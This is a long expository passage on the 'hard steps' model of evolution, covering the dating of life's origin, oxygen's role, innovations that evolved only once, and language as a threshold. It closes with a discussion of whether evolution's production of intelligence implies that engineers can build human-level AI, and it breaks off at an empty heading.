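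The estimated number of hard steps also changes when scientists revise how long they expect the Earth to stay habitable. In 1983 Carter assumed that the window would last as long as the Sun's supply of hydrogen, about ten billion years. Half of it had passed, which suggested one or two hard steps. By 2007 climate models had cut the expected remaining time from about five billion years to one, and he raised his estimate to between four and eight steps. A calculation published in 2024 puts the remaining time at up to 1.8 billion years, which would lower the best estimate to two or three.

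Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways the simple model could mislead. Some steps may involve a fixed delay, such as the time microbes needed to fill the air with oxygen. Delays leave less time for chance, so fewer hard steps fit. If delays took up 2.2 billion of the 5.5 billion years, the best match falls from four hard steps to two. Disasters have the opposite effect. If an asteroid can wipe out the organisms that have completed a step, the planets where intelligence evolves will tend to be those that moved on to the next step quickly, and the model will underestimate the number of hard steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes this effect.

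The model also can't be used to detect dead ends. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but the first design prevents others from evolving and usually can't be extended to human-level intelligence. Most planets would then fail at this step, but those where the first design could be extended would show no delay there.

### Why success hides difficulty

The unknown chances cancel out, which has a surprising consequence. *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), illustrates it with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. With unlimited time, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Only about one attempt in 10,000 opens all five within the hour, and we hear only about the successful attempts.

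In one of Hanson's successful runs, the times are about 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. The two short times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but the other three don't show which lock normally takes an hour and which takes a hundred hours. Shulman and Bostrom add that if one of the locks took a million years on average, its average time in successful runs would still be only 12 to 18 minutes, because any run where it took over an hour would have failed.

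The same applies to the history of life. If complex cells took a billion years to evolve from simpler ones, the expected time for that step could have been a few billion years or a billion billion. Hanson's post *New Hard Steps Results* adds the condition that each step must have a constant chance of happening per unit of time.

On average, the gaps between hard steps should equal one another and the time left after the last step. The record roughly fits this pattern. Mills and colleagues surveyed earlier lists of hard steps and found five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, the longest is only two to three times the shortest, and about a billion years remain.

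This is weaker support than it seems. The model predicts equal gaps only when averaged over many planets, and Carter notes that on any one planet they should vary by about as much as their average length. If the model is exactly right, the longest of four gaps will be more than three times the shortest on nine in ten successful planets, so the gaps on Earth are, if anything, more regular than it predicts. People also chose the candidate steps after seeing the dates. Carter divides the Earth's past into four eons, two of them about twice as long as the others, and assigns two hard steps to each long eon and one to each short one. Someone with that much freedom in choosing and assigning steps could find regular spacing in many histories.

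The model is more informative about the recent past. If there were four hard steps and the last was the evolution of humans, the chance that another fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period contained at most one hard step. That step could still have been extremely improbable, like opening the lock that takes a million years.

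### What the early start of life shows

Life appeared early in the window, so many scientists have concluded that it starts easily. Carter's reasoning casts doubt on this as well. If evolution usually needs about 3.7 billion years to get from microbes to human-level intelligence, life had to begin by about 2.8 billion years ago for intelligence to evolve before the window closes. Anyone who studies the question will therefore live on a planet where life started fairly early, even if it hardly ever starts.

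Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, modeled this statistically and found that the answer depended largely on the choice of prior. With some reasonable priors, the early start was consistent with life being arbitrarily rare. They had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve after life begins, and tried values of 1, 2 and 3.1 billion years.

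In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping treats that time as unknown too and estimates it together with the rate at which life begins. He uses a period that runs from 4.404 billion years ago, when the Earth had liquid water, to 0.9 billion years from now, when he expects plants to die out. He then looks for the lowest odds of a fast origin of life over a slow one that the dates allow, whatever the rate at which intelligence evolves.

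The lowest odds occur when intelligence is a hard step, because selection then hides the most. In that case the formula follows from the model above. If life starts almost at once, intelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the window *T*, so the probability density for its arriving today is 1/*T*. If life is a hard step too, every ordered pair of dates is equally likely, with a density of 2/*T*². The density for life starting within a time *t* and intelligence arriving today is then 2*t*/*T*². Dividing the first density by this one gives odds of *T*/2*t* in favour of a fast origin. (When *t* is large, the formula needs a correction because life must start early enough for the rest to fit.)

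| Earliest evidence of life | Age | Minimum odds for a fast origin |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils from Western Australia | 3.465 billion years | 2.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 billion years | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated date of the last universal common ancestor | 4.2 billion years | 13 to 1 |

The last row comes from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping 2025). In 2024 biologists dated the last common ancestor of all living things by comparing genes that had duplicated before it lived. Using that date, the paper finds that the odds stay above 10 to 1, a conventional threshold for strong evidence, however long the Earth remains habitable. Kipping cautions that the date may be wrong. He also points out that life could start quickly on planets like the Earth and still be rare, if there are few such planets.

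Kipping's figure of 13 to 1 also depends on treating everything after the origin of life as one process. If four hard steps followed the origin of life, the same calculation gives about 5.6 to 1, because a planet that must fit in more hard steps later is more likely to have got through the first one early. The early start still favours a fast origin, but less strongly. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) similarly holds that Kipping's analysis reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

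*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises a different objection to Carter's treatment of life's origin, from the physicist Daniel Whitmire. Carter treats the existence of life on Earth as certain whether or not life starts easily. Whitmire argues that we should ask how probable life was before it began, as scientists do when they test a new theory against facts they already knew. His objection revives the dispute over whether our existence counts as evidence, so it can't settle what the dates alone show.

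We would learn little about intelligence from a fast origin of life. It would remove one candidate from the list of hard steps, but we estimate the number of steps from the habitable time left after intelligence evolved, which would barely change. If we count from 4.2 billion years ago, the best match is still about four hard steps, all after the origin of life.

### What the late arrival of intelligence shows

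Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fix the number at four (life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) and estimate how long each would be expected to take. The dates they use are about 4.1 to 3.5 billion years ago for life, 1.9 to 1.6 billion for complex cells, 1.2 billion for sex and the present for intelligence. They expect complex life to become impossible in 0.8 to 1.3 billion years.

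Their prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of expected time. The shortest expected time they allow is 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, or about five minutes, roughly the time the quickest bacteria take to divide. They then correct for selection by dividing the probability of the dates by the probability that all four transitions happened in time. After this correction, the probability of the dates levels off above zero as the expected times grow, so no expected time is too long to fit the evidence.

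They conclude that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. With priors they consider reasonable, there is a substantial chance that intelligence evolves on fewer than one habitable planet in 10²⁴. If intelligence is that rare, humans are probably alone in the observable universe.

Much of this conclusion depends on how long the prior allows expected times to be, as in the example of the two limits. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues defend very long expected times by arguing that some transitions may need a particular combination of many parts. A chain of 300 amino acids can fold into more than 10²⁸⁵ shapes, so a random search for the right one would take far longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold within seconds because evolution has favoured chains that fold easily, but before life began there was no evolution to select them.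 The argument therefore makes very long waits plausible for the origin of life, but it is weaker for intelligence, which evolved in animals that had been under selection for hundreds of millions of years.

In a 2020 paper, Kipping draws a much milder conclusion about intelligence from similar dates. He asks in what share of reruns of Earth's history intelligence would evolve, and looks for a prior on that share that favours neither success nor failure. With this prior, the dates give odds of only 3 to 2 (a 60% probability) that intelligence is rare. He expects life to return in most reruns, but writes that "intelligence may not be as inevitable".

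The two papers disagree mainly because their priors differ. The dates can't distinguish a hard step from an extremely hard one, so they can't justify a figure like one in 10²⁴ without relying on the prior. They are evidence against intelligence evolving quickly on a planet whose conditions suited it from the start, but they don't establish whether Earth was such a planet.

### Oxygen and the late opening of the window

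Carter rejected the idea that intelligence takes a short time to evolve on average, partly because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay on Earth. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth historians can think of several. If Earth was unsuitable for humans for most of its history, they might have evolved fairly soon after it became suitable.

Their main example is oxygen. The air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen stabilised near its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago. The table shows how much oxygen each candidate step needs and when that level was reliably available.

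| Step | Minimum oxygen, compared with today | When the air reached that level | When the step happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago | 1.9 to 1.6 billion years ago |
| Animals | About 0.1% to 1%, disputed | Disputed, but not before 2.4 billion years ago | By about 0.6 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53% to 59% | About 0.4 billion years ago | Now |
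| Industry based on fire | About 88% | About 0.4 billion years ago | Now |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. On these estimates, the air has had enough oxygen for humans for only the last 9% of the Earth's history. Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps, because life began without it and photosynthesis produced it. Mills and colleagues suggest that the timing of those steps depended on other conditions, such as the formation of oceans, the end of sterilising meteorite impacts and perhaps the cooling of seas that were once too hot for photosynthesising bacteria. The temperature of those early seas is still disputed.

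If the window for humans opened only 0.4 billion years ago and closes in 1.1 billion, it is 1.5 billion years long and we arrived about a quarter of the way through. With one hard step after the window opened, 27% of successful planets would produce observers at least that early, compared with 7% for two steps and 0.5% for four. The dates would then give little reason to think there were any hard steps between early land animals and humans, and good reason to doubt there were several.

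Oxygen explains less about the earlier steps. Complex cells appeared at least 300 million years after the air had enough oxygen for them. By some estimates, there was also enough for animals hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils. A lack of oxygen can explain a delay only until there was enough, so something else must account for the rest.

Carter had considered the objection in 2007. He conceded that if astronomy or geology alone determined when oxygen rose, the window would be only about two billion years long and his estimate would fall back to one or two hard steps. But he thought it more likely that evolution caused the rise. Following the palaeobiologist William Schopf, he suggested that sexual reproduction sped up evolution and produced new kinds of organism, whose buried remains kept carbon from combining with oxygen. Oxygen would then have risen late because a hard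 step had to happen first.

Mills and colleagues agree that life produced the oxygen, but think the rise was bound to happen once photosynthesis had evolved. Estimates of how long the first rise took range from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. If oxygen always takes about two billion years to build up, the delay isn't evidence that the rise was improbable. But if the rise needed a lucky event that usually takes far longer, it was itself a hard step. The record of one planet can't distinguish these cases, and Mills and colleagues accept that a version of Carter's model would still hold if the rise of oxygen was unlikely. They claim to have proposed a testable alternative to his model, not to have refuted it.

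### Hanson's reply and the tests that could decide

Hanson answered Mills and colleagues in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which separates four kinds of step. Some wait for outside conditions to change, some take a fixed time, and some are repeated searches with a constant chance of success, like the locks. In the fourth kind, which he calls "try-once", a planet settles permanently into one state, which may or may not be the right one. He grants that any particular event in the Earth's history might have been delayed until conditions were suitable. But he thinks they don't explain why the gaps between major steps are so similar to each other and to the time left. He considers this a remarkable coincidence if there were no hard steps.

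He is right that the oxygen account doesn't predict it. If geology set the pace, we still need to explain why oxygen took billions of years to build up, rather than millions or trillions, when the Sun's lifetime is also measured in billions. But regular spacing is only modest evidence for hard steps, for the reasons given above, and the time left is a single data point, consistent with anything from one hard step to a dozen.

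Hanson's other objection is that we see no sign of alien civilisations. He uses the term Great Filter for whatever combination of obstacles stops lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread visibly across space, and he estimates that such civilisations appear only about once per million galaxies. If there were no hard steps in our past, either there were try-once steps that nearly every planet fails, or the obstacle lies ahead of us. Mills and colleagues reply that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little. That is a good answer about radio signals but a less convincing one about colonisation, because Mills and colleagues also note that even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, a hundredth of its age.

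The disagreement continues. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses both Carter's original candidates (the genetic code and a final advance in the brain) and the alternative proposed by Mills and colleagues.

Other planets offer the best chance of settling whether the evolution of intelligence required hard steps. Mills and colleagues propose using telescopes to look for gases produced by life in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, such gases should be rare. If life starts easily but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis (or the rise of oxygen itself) is hard, many planets should have other gases produced by life but not oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air should be common, older planets should tend to have more of it, and signs of technology should be common on planets that are old enough. Spiegel and Turner point out that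 finding even one case in the Solar System of life that began independently of ours would be much stronger evidence that life starts easily than its early start on Earth.

Red dwarf stars provide a test of the hard-steps model. They make up about three quarters of ordinary stars and last far longer than the Sun. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available, so with four steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is 10,000 times as likely to produce intelligence. If planets around red dwarfs can support complex life, nearly all observers should live there, and it would be very surprising that we don't. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that these planets are uninhabitable. Finding that many of them stay habitable for tens of billions of years would be strong evidence against the idea that our evolution required several hard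 steps.

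## Innovations that evolved only once

Nearly every candidate for a hard step is a trait known to have arisen only once. The usual five are life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Biologists infer a single origin when everything with the trait descends from one ancestor that already had it. All animals, for example, belong to one branch of the tree of life. Eyes evolved dozens of times, so biologists don't consider them hard to evolve. Many also reason in reverse that a trait with one origin must be improbable. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler made uniqueness a formal test for hard steps.

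A single origin is weaker evidence of improbability than it looks. Suppose a trait has the same chance of arising in every period, earlier origins don't affect later ones, and every origin leaves evidence. If the expected number of origins in Earth's history is *m*, the chance of exactly one, given that there was at least one, is *m*/(e^*m* − 1). We assume at least one origin because humans could not exist unless every step necessary for them had happened.

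| Expected number of origins | Chance of exactly one, given at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 99.95% |

Finding only one origin of a trait is strong evidence against a theory that predicts about ten. But it barely helps us tell whether the trait would arise on one planet in ten or one in a thousand. The evidence is also much weaker if the first origin prevented others, or if others happened and left no trace.

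### Improbable, blocked or lost

Mills and colleagues give three possible explanations for an innovation that appears to have evolved only once. It may really have been improbable. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* (2026) uses the term *Black Swan* for such events, which are rare because many factors had to come together. Alternatively, the trait may be easy to evolve, but the first organisms to have it prevented others from evolving it. Or it may have evolved several times, but only one of those lineages survived.

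In what biologists call a priority effect, the first lineage to acquire a trait occupies the niche and prevents later independent origins. Charles Darwin used the idea to explain why new life doesn't keep arising from simple chemicals. Today, he wrote in a letter, "such matter would be instantly devoured or absorbed". A successful lineage can also change the environment so much that its own origin could not happen again. William Bains and Dirk Schulze-Makuch call this "pulling up the ladder" in *The Cosmic Zoo* (2016). For instance, life probably began in air without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added it.

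In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) describe how a priority effect could operate on light harvesting, which evolved twice. Plants and many bacteria use chlorophyll in large protein complexes, which get a lot of energy from each unit of light. Other microbes use a single small protein containing the pigment retinal, which gets less energy from the light but takes far fewer resources to build. In their mathematical model, chlorophyll does better in dim light and retinal in bright light, and the advantage switches at roughly a tenth of full sunlight. This is close to the level at which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean. A third system would start out inefficient, so one of the two existing systems would outcompete it at any light level.

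The model gives a good reason why a third system would fail, but no evidence that one ever began to evolve. It also doesn't show how hard it was to evolve oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, a later development of the chlorophyll system.

The table applies the two alternatives to improbability to all five candidates, mostly following Mills and colleagues.

| Candidate | What could have blocked a second origin | What could have hidden other origins |
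|---|---|---|
| Life | Existing organisms ate or outcompeted new ones, and oxygen later ruined the conditions | By one estimate, life could have begun ten or more times with one line surviving |
| Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis | The first cyanobacteria outcompeted beginners | Extinct microbes seldom leave fossils that reveal how they fed |
| Complex cells | Established complex cells took the available niches | Some puzzling early fossils may come from separate mergers of simpler cells |
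| Animals | Animals quickly filled the niches open to bodies like theirs | Similar lineages may have died out |
| Humans | Humans displaced or pre-empted rivals | An early technological species might have left little trace |

Some of these possibilities are contested. Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle, for example, think complex cells may have had near relatives that died out, but call the idea that complex cells outcompeted these relatives "ecologically naive".

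Whether animals count as a one-off also depends on how the innovation is described. Complex bodies made of many cells evolved in at least four other lineages, including land plants and the fungi that form mushrooms, but only animals have such bodies with cells that can swallow other cells. The rigid walls of plant and fungal cells prevent this.

### Vermeij's test

Some innovations may seem to have evolved only once because evidence of their other origins has been lost. If so, supposedly unique innovations should tend to be old, because there has been more time to lose the evidence. In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, Vermeij (2006) compared 23 supposedly unique innovations, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly, including eyes, ears and venom injection. The supposedly unique ones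 were significantly older. Live Science reports that most of them date from more than half a billion years ago, though human language does not.

Vermeij also checked whether independent origins are easy to lose. He looked at groups that had each independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently, such as the labral tooth, which some sea snails use to attack prey. Mills and colleagues report that 50% to 75% of the groups with a fossil record are known from five or fewer species. A group that small can die out without leaving a recognisable fossil. If innovations a billion years ago had similar fates, many repeated origins would now be invisible. Barrow and Tipler thought they had ruled this out by considering only traits that depend on many genes, because a lineage that lost such a trait would keep traces of it. But their argument doesn't cover lineages that died out, since these have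 no living descendants to examine.

The age difference fits other explanations equally well. Early evolution may really have been less repeatable, or early lineages may have blocked later ones more often by filling the many empty niches. A later study by Vermeij and Tracy Thomson, described by UC Davis, gives some support to these alternatives. Early molluscs evolved a unique trait about once every 2 million years, but after about 444 million years ago the rate fell to one every 9 million years. Shells fossilise well, so lost evidence is a less convincing explanation for molluscs than for microbes.

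### The second origin of photosynthetic organelles

Complex cells gained photosynthesis by taking in a bacterium at least twice, though biologists once thought it had happened only once. Plants and algae photosynthesise in plastids, compartments descended from a bacterium that a complex cell took in more than 1.5 billion years ago. Almost all photosynthetic complex cells got their plastids from that event, either by descent or by taking in another cell that already had them. But an ancestor of some species of *Paulinella*, a small amoeba, took in a different bacterium much more recently, between about 60 and 200 million years ago.

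The bacterium has become part of the amoeba. *How Really Ancient Is Paulinella Chromatophora?* reports that the bacterium keeps about 850 protein-coding genes, compared with 2,917 in a free-living relative. The amoeba now makes some of the proteins the bacterium needs and sends them into it. Pardasani, Palka and colleagues (2025), in *Paulinella acadia sp. nov., a New Photosynthetic Species*, describe a fourth photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, found on a fairly well-studied beach near Vancouver. The older origin of plastids has led to an estimated 450,000 to 500,000 living species. Mills and colleagues point out that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out more than half a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that plastids had evolved twice.

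*Paulinella* also counts against the strongest claims about priority effects. It acquired photosynthesis in a world already full of algae and plants, so these established competitors did not completely block a newcomer. They may still have limited its success, since it has only four species, but that number might instead reflect how young the lineage is.

The case is weaker evidence about the origin of complex cells, because *Paulinella*'s ancestor was already a complex cell, and some of its living relatives feed on bacteria by engulfing them. The first complex cells probably arose when much simpler cells merged without the machinery for engulfing others. Even plastids have only two known origins, more than a billion years apart.

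### Why humans are alone

Most evidence of other recent species like us should still exist, but there has been little time for a second one to evolve. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Suppose that species with human-level intelligence arise independently every 10 million years on average, which would make them very common by geological standards. The chance of a second arising within 300,000 years of the first would still be only about 3%. Almost any theory therefore predicts that the first species to study its own origins will be the only one of its kind, so the fact that we are alone today is almost no evidence that our evolution was improbable.

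Priority effects would make a second species with human-like intelligence even less likely. Mills and colleagues suggest that such intelligence may have evolved several times among the hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees), or even among primates generally, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Humans now also control much of the land and food that another such species would need. This is a reasonable explanation for why we have no living rivals, but it can't explain why dinosaurs and early monkeys didn't develop technology before humans existed, or why Australia's animals didn't while the continent was isolated.

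The time before humans is better evidence, but only its length is informative, because the first technological species on any planet will find no predecessor. Mussini estimates that vertebrates with the traits needed for cumulative culture existed mainly after about 34 million years ago. If a technological species then took 10 million years to appear on average, the chance that the first would take at least 34 million years was only 3%, compared with 71% if the average was 100 million years. The delay is therefore evidence against intelligence evolving very quickly once animals have these traits, but little evidence against it usually taking 100 million years.

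Drawing on work by Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank, Mills and colleagues also argue that an earlier industrial civilisation in the last 540 million years could have left chemical traces that are hard to distinguish from natural ones, though they do not claim that there was one. A short-lived civilisation would be easy to miss, much easier than a species that made tools for millions of years. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, and hominins probably made them. An animal with language but no durable tools could have escaped notice more easily.

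### What other hominins show

The Neanderthals are the best candidates for a second species with human-level intelligence. Their ancestors separated from ours more than half a million years ago. They had brains as large as ours, used fire and made stone tools that took skill and planning. Researchers dispute whether Neanderthals had language like ours and whether competition with our species drove them to extinction, although some mathematical models suggest that it could have. The two species interbred, so Neanderthals were partly absorbed as well as replaced.

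If Neanderthals had full language, they and modern humans may have inherited it from their common ancestor, in which case it evolved once. Or each species may have developed it after the split, in which case it evolved twice, but from an ancestor that already had a large brain, skilled hands and a long tradition of toolmaking. A second origin would be good evidence that language evolves easily from such an ancestor, but it would show little about whether language would evolve in a replay that starts with early primates.

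Neanderthals never farmed or built machines, but that doesn't prove they couldn't have. Modern humans didn't farm for most of their history either. An observer 50,000 years ago might have struggled to tell which of the two species, if either, would build radio telescopes.

Hominins did not all evolve toward larger brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until roughly 50,000 years ago, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. Archaeologists found stone tools near its bones. So even within our own small branch, some lineages survived for a long time without evolving a large brain, or after losing one.

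### Language and cumulative culture as a barrier

Mills and colleagues cite the abilities of other animals as evidence against human uniqueness. These abilities suggest that most components of human intelligence were available to evolution, but they don't show how often the components would combine in one lineage, or whether that lineage could then improve them gradually.

A small difference in ability can have a large effect on culture. Suppose each generation invents one technique and passes on a fixed share of all the techniques it knows. The stock levels off at two techniques if that share is 50%, ten if it is 90%, and a hundred if it is 99%. Slightly more accurate teaching and copying could therefore separate a species with a few traditions from one with a growing technology. The wide gap between human and chimpanzee culture doesn't by itself prove that the biological difference was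 hard to evolve.

In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1996) give a reason why the ability to learn complicated skills from others might have been hard to evolve. The ability has drawbacks, such as the demands of a larger brain, and brings little benefit until the group has complicated skills to teach. But the group can't accumulate those skills until enough of its members can learn them. Selection may therefore keep the ability rare, even if it would benefit everyone once it was common. Some other advantage would have to help it spread at first.

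According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, Vermeij thinks human language is so useful that it would evolve again in a replay, at a different time and in a somewhat different form. His survey gives this prediction little support. He argues that innovations that seem unique are mostly ancient, so evidence of their other origins may have been lost, but language is clearly recent. Even a useful trait may not evolve again if its early stages give no advantage.

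### The genetic code and language as the two hard thresholds

In the 2026 preprint *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues build a general theory around a similar problem. They propose that two steps on the way to a technological society, the genetic code and symbolic language, were harder than the rest. Each step required a code and something able to interpret it, and the code and its interpreter were of little use without each other.

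In the genetic code, each group of three DNA letters stands for an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins, or marks the end of a protein. Ribosomes and other molecules read the letters and assemble the protein. But the instructions for making those molecules are also written in the DNA, so a cell can build new ones only if it already has some to read the instructions.

Prokopenko and colleagues express this with a code *C* and an interpreter *I*. The code must specify the interpreter, so *I* = *f*(*C*). Organisms with that interpreter must preserve and copy the code, so *C* = *g*(*I*). Evolution has to find a pair that satisfies both equations and survives errors. On this account, complex cells and animals did not need a new code of this kind, though they may have been hard to evolve for other reasons.

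For language, the code is a set of words and grammatical rules, and the interpreter is a community that understands them. A new word is useless to a speaker if nobody else understands it. People also use language to teach language, and to pass on the customs and skills that make it worth having. The definition excludes the honeybee's dance, which tells other bees where to find food they can't see, because bees can't negate a message, put one inside another, or build up a body of knowledge from past dances.

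This circular dependence is weaker for language than for the genetic code. Genes build most of a child's brain before the child learns a word, and animals can understand calls and gestures without language, so a brain partly able to interpret language could have existed before language did. Prokopenko and colleagues also accept that apes may be capable of more language than they would ever evolve in the wild. Both points make it easier to imagine language evolving gradually than the genetic code doing so.

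### Why coordination could be hard

Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to explain why evolution might fail at these thresholds. One example is the Stag Hunt, in which each player can hunt a hare alone or join a partner to hunt a stag. With invented payoffs, a hare is always worth 7, while a stag is worth 10 if both players hunt it and nothing to a player who tries alone. Hunting stag therefore pays better on average only if the partner is more than 70% likely to cooperate. Cooperation spreads in a group where more than 70% cooperate and declines where fewer do, and either outcome is stable once the group reaches it.

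Language poses the same kind of problem, because a convention is useful only when enough others share it. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that the two problems were linked, because better communication makes joint hunting more reliable and successful hunting rewards better communication. A failure in either can undo progress in the other. They suspect that the combined system has a saddle point, a balance that is stable in some directions and unstable in others, like that of a ball resting on a mountain pass. Evolution would have to follow a narrow route towards this point and end up on the side where communication and joint hunting both take hold.

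The link could also have helped. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry suggests that early *Homo erectus*, short of fruit, began to scavenge from the carcasses of large animals. An individual who found a carcass would have had to tell others who couldn't see it, recruit them and rely on them to drive off competitors. Successful groups gained a large reward, so even crude signals about absent things might have been useful from the start.

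Saddle points don't show that a step is improbable, because every Stag Hunt has a dividing line between success and failure. How often populations cross it depends on where they start and how much they vary. Suppose each member of a group has a 10% chance of trying to hunt stag, independently of the others. With the payoffs above, a group of eight needs six stag hunters before cooperation pays for all of them, which happens by chance about once in 43,000 tries. A group of 20 needs 15, which happens about once in 100 billion. Many small bands over thousands of generations could therefore make an unlikely crossing almost certain, while large groups might never make it. Prokopenko and colleagues have no estimates of the real numbers. They say their analysis is meant to diagnose where the difficulty lies, not to simulate it in detail, and they call their main claim a conjecture.

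### What would test the conjecture

The dates of the two steps can't test this conjecture. On this view, the genetic code could have appeared early and still be rare, because populations that missed the chance to evolve it might have settled permanently into a way of life without it. The conjecture is therefore harder to refute with the geological record than the hard-steps model, which requires long waits.

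Prokopenko and colleagues propose one test of their way of marking the threshold. Human languages appear to be close to the most efficient possible codes in a certain mathematical sense, and animal communication systems appear not to be. If researchers found an animal system that was equally efficient but supported nothing like human culture, the proposal would fail. But the test only concerns where the threshold lies. Even if humans turn out to be the only animals past it, that won't show how often other lineages would cross it.

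Researchers could address that more directly by simulating many populations that evolve signals and cooperation together, with realistic costs and group sizes, and counting how many develop an open-ended language. If the conjecture is right, few would, even when individuals have the memory and learning ability they need. If most populations succeeded across a wide range of conditions, language would seem a poor candidate for a hard step. A result that depended closely on the chosen payoffs would be weak evidence until someone had measured those payoffs in real animals.

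As with the origin of life in general, the most informative discovery about the genetic code would be nearby life that began independently, provided it had its own code and machinery for reading it. Chemists could also try to get a simple translation system to evolve from molecules that have none. Success under plausible early conditions would count against the conjecture. Failure would be weaker evidence, because laboratory experiments can't run for as long or over as large an area as chemistry on the early Earth did.

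## From evolved intelligence to artificial intelligence

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers ought to be able to build something similar deliberately. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976, and the philosopher David Chalmers stated it more formally in 2010. Both thought engineers could feasibly build human-level AI within this century, which is a stronger claim than that it is possible.

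Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he thought clever animals had done the same for intelligence. Chalmers's version has two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long. Hardly any scientist would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the second.

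### Possible, easy to evolve, easy to build

Human brains prove that a physical object running on about 20 watts can have human-level intelligence, and they would prove this even if they had evolved on only one planet in the universe. Whether such brains evolve easily, on a large share of planets with life, is a separate question, and whether engineers can easily build something equivalent is another.

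Some things are easy to build but hard to evolve. People have made wheels for thousands of years, but no animal moves on them. Other things evolved early and are hard to build. Every bacterium can copy itself from simple nutrients, and engineers have never made a machine that can. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that if engineers could soon match anything evolution had done with the same computing power, supercomputers should be better than they are at matching a spider's vision and agility.

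Abilities can also emerge in a different order in AI than in evolution. Spiders were hunting hundreds of millions of years before any animal did algebra, but computers could do algebra long before robots could move well. Moravec himself wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was easier to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Intelligence may still be easy both to evolve and to build, but we can't infer one from the other.

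### Judging by how hard the problem is

Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the evolutionary argument. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, makes no assumption about how engineers will build AI. Its first premise is that if evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard" for evolution. The second is that if it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. The third is that if it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. Shulman and Bostrom accept the third premise for the sake of argument and examine the other two.

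To claim that intelligence was non-hard to evolve is to claim that working designs for a mind are common enough, and connected by enough small improvements, for a blind search to find one. Eric Baum, a computer scientist, very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. If each had tested a different stretch of DNA, even 10⁴⁰ creatures could have covered every possible sequence only up to about 66 letters long, and the human genome has about three billion. Evolution must therefore have improved designs step by step, which suggests that small improvements connected them.

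But Baum considered only the Earth. If evolution had run as many trials on each of 10²² planets, the trials together could have covered every sequence up to about 103 letters. That is still far too short to specify a brain, though it might be long enough for one crucial part that evolution could not have reached gradually but could have found by luck.

Clever animals outside the human line narrow down where luck could have played a part in the evolution of human intelligence. Shulman suggests that if evolving a brain like ours took luck, the luck lay either in a hard step from brains like theirs to ours or in a common ancestor whose nervous system was unusually easy to extend.

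The difference matters to engineers. If the common ancestor had an unusually good design, every living animal with a brain inherited some version of it, and researchers can study and copy it without repeating the luck that produced it. A hard step between crows and humans would be harder to deal with, because only human brains would contain the solution, and those are difficult to experiment on. Engineers would still have billions of working examples to learn from, which evolution did not have.

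The other disputed premise is that a problem non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Accepting it requires some confidence in engineers, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that this confidence must come from somewhere other than evolution, or the argument is circular. Too much confidence makes the argument unnecessary, because sufficiently clever engineers would succeed even at something extremely difficult to evolve. The argument is useful only to people who think engineers can probably match evolution but may not be able to do much better.

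### Rerunning evolution on a computer

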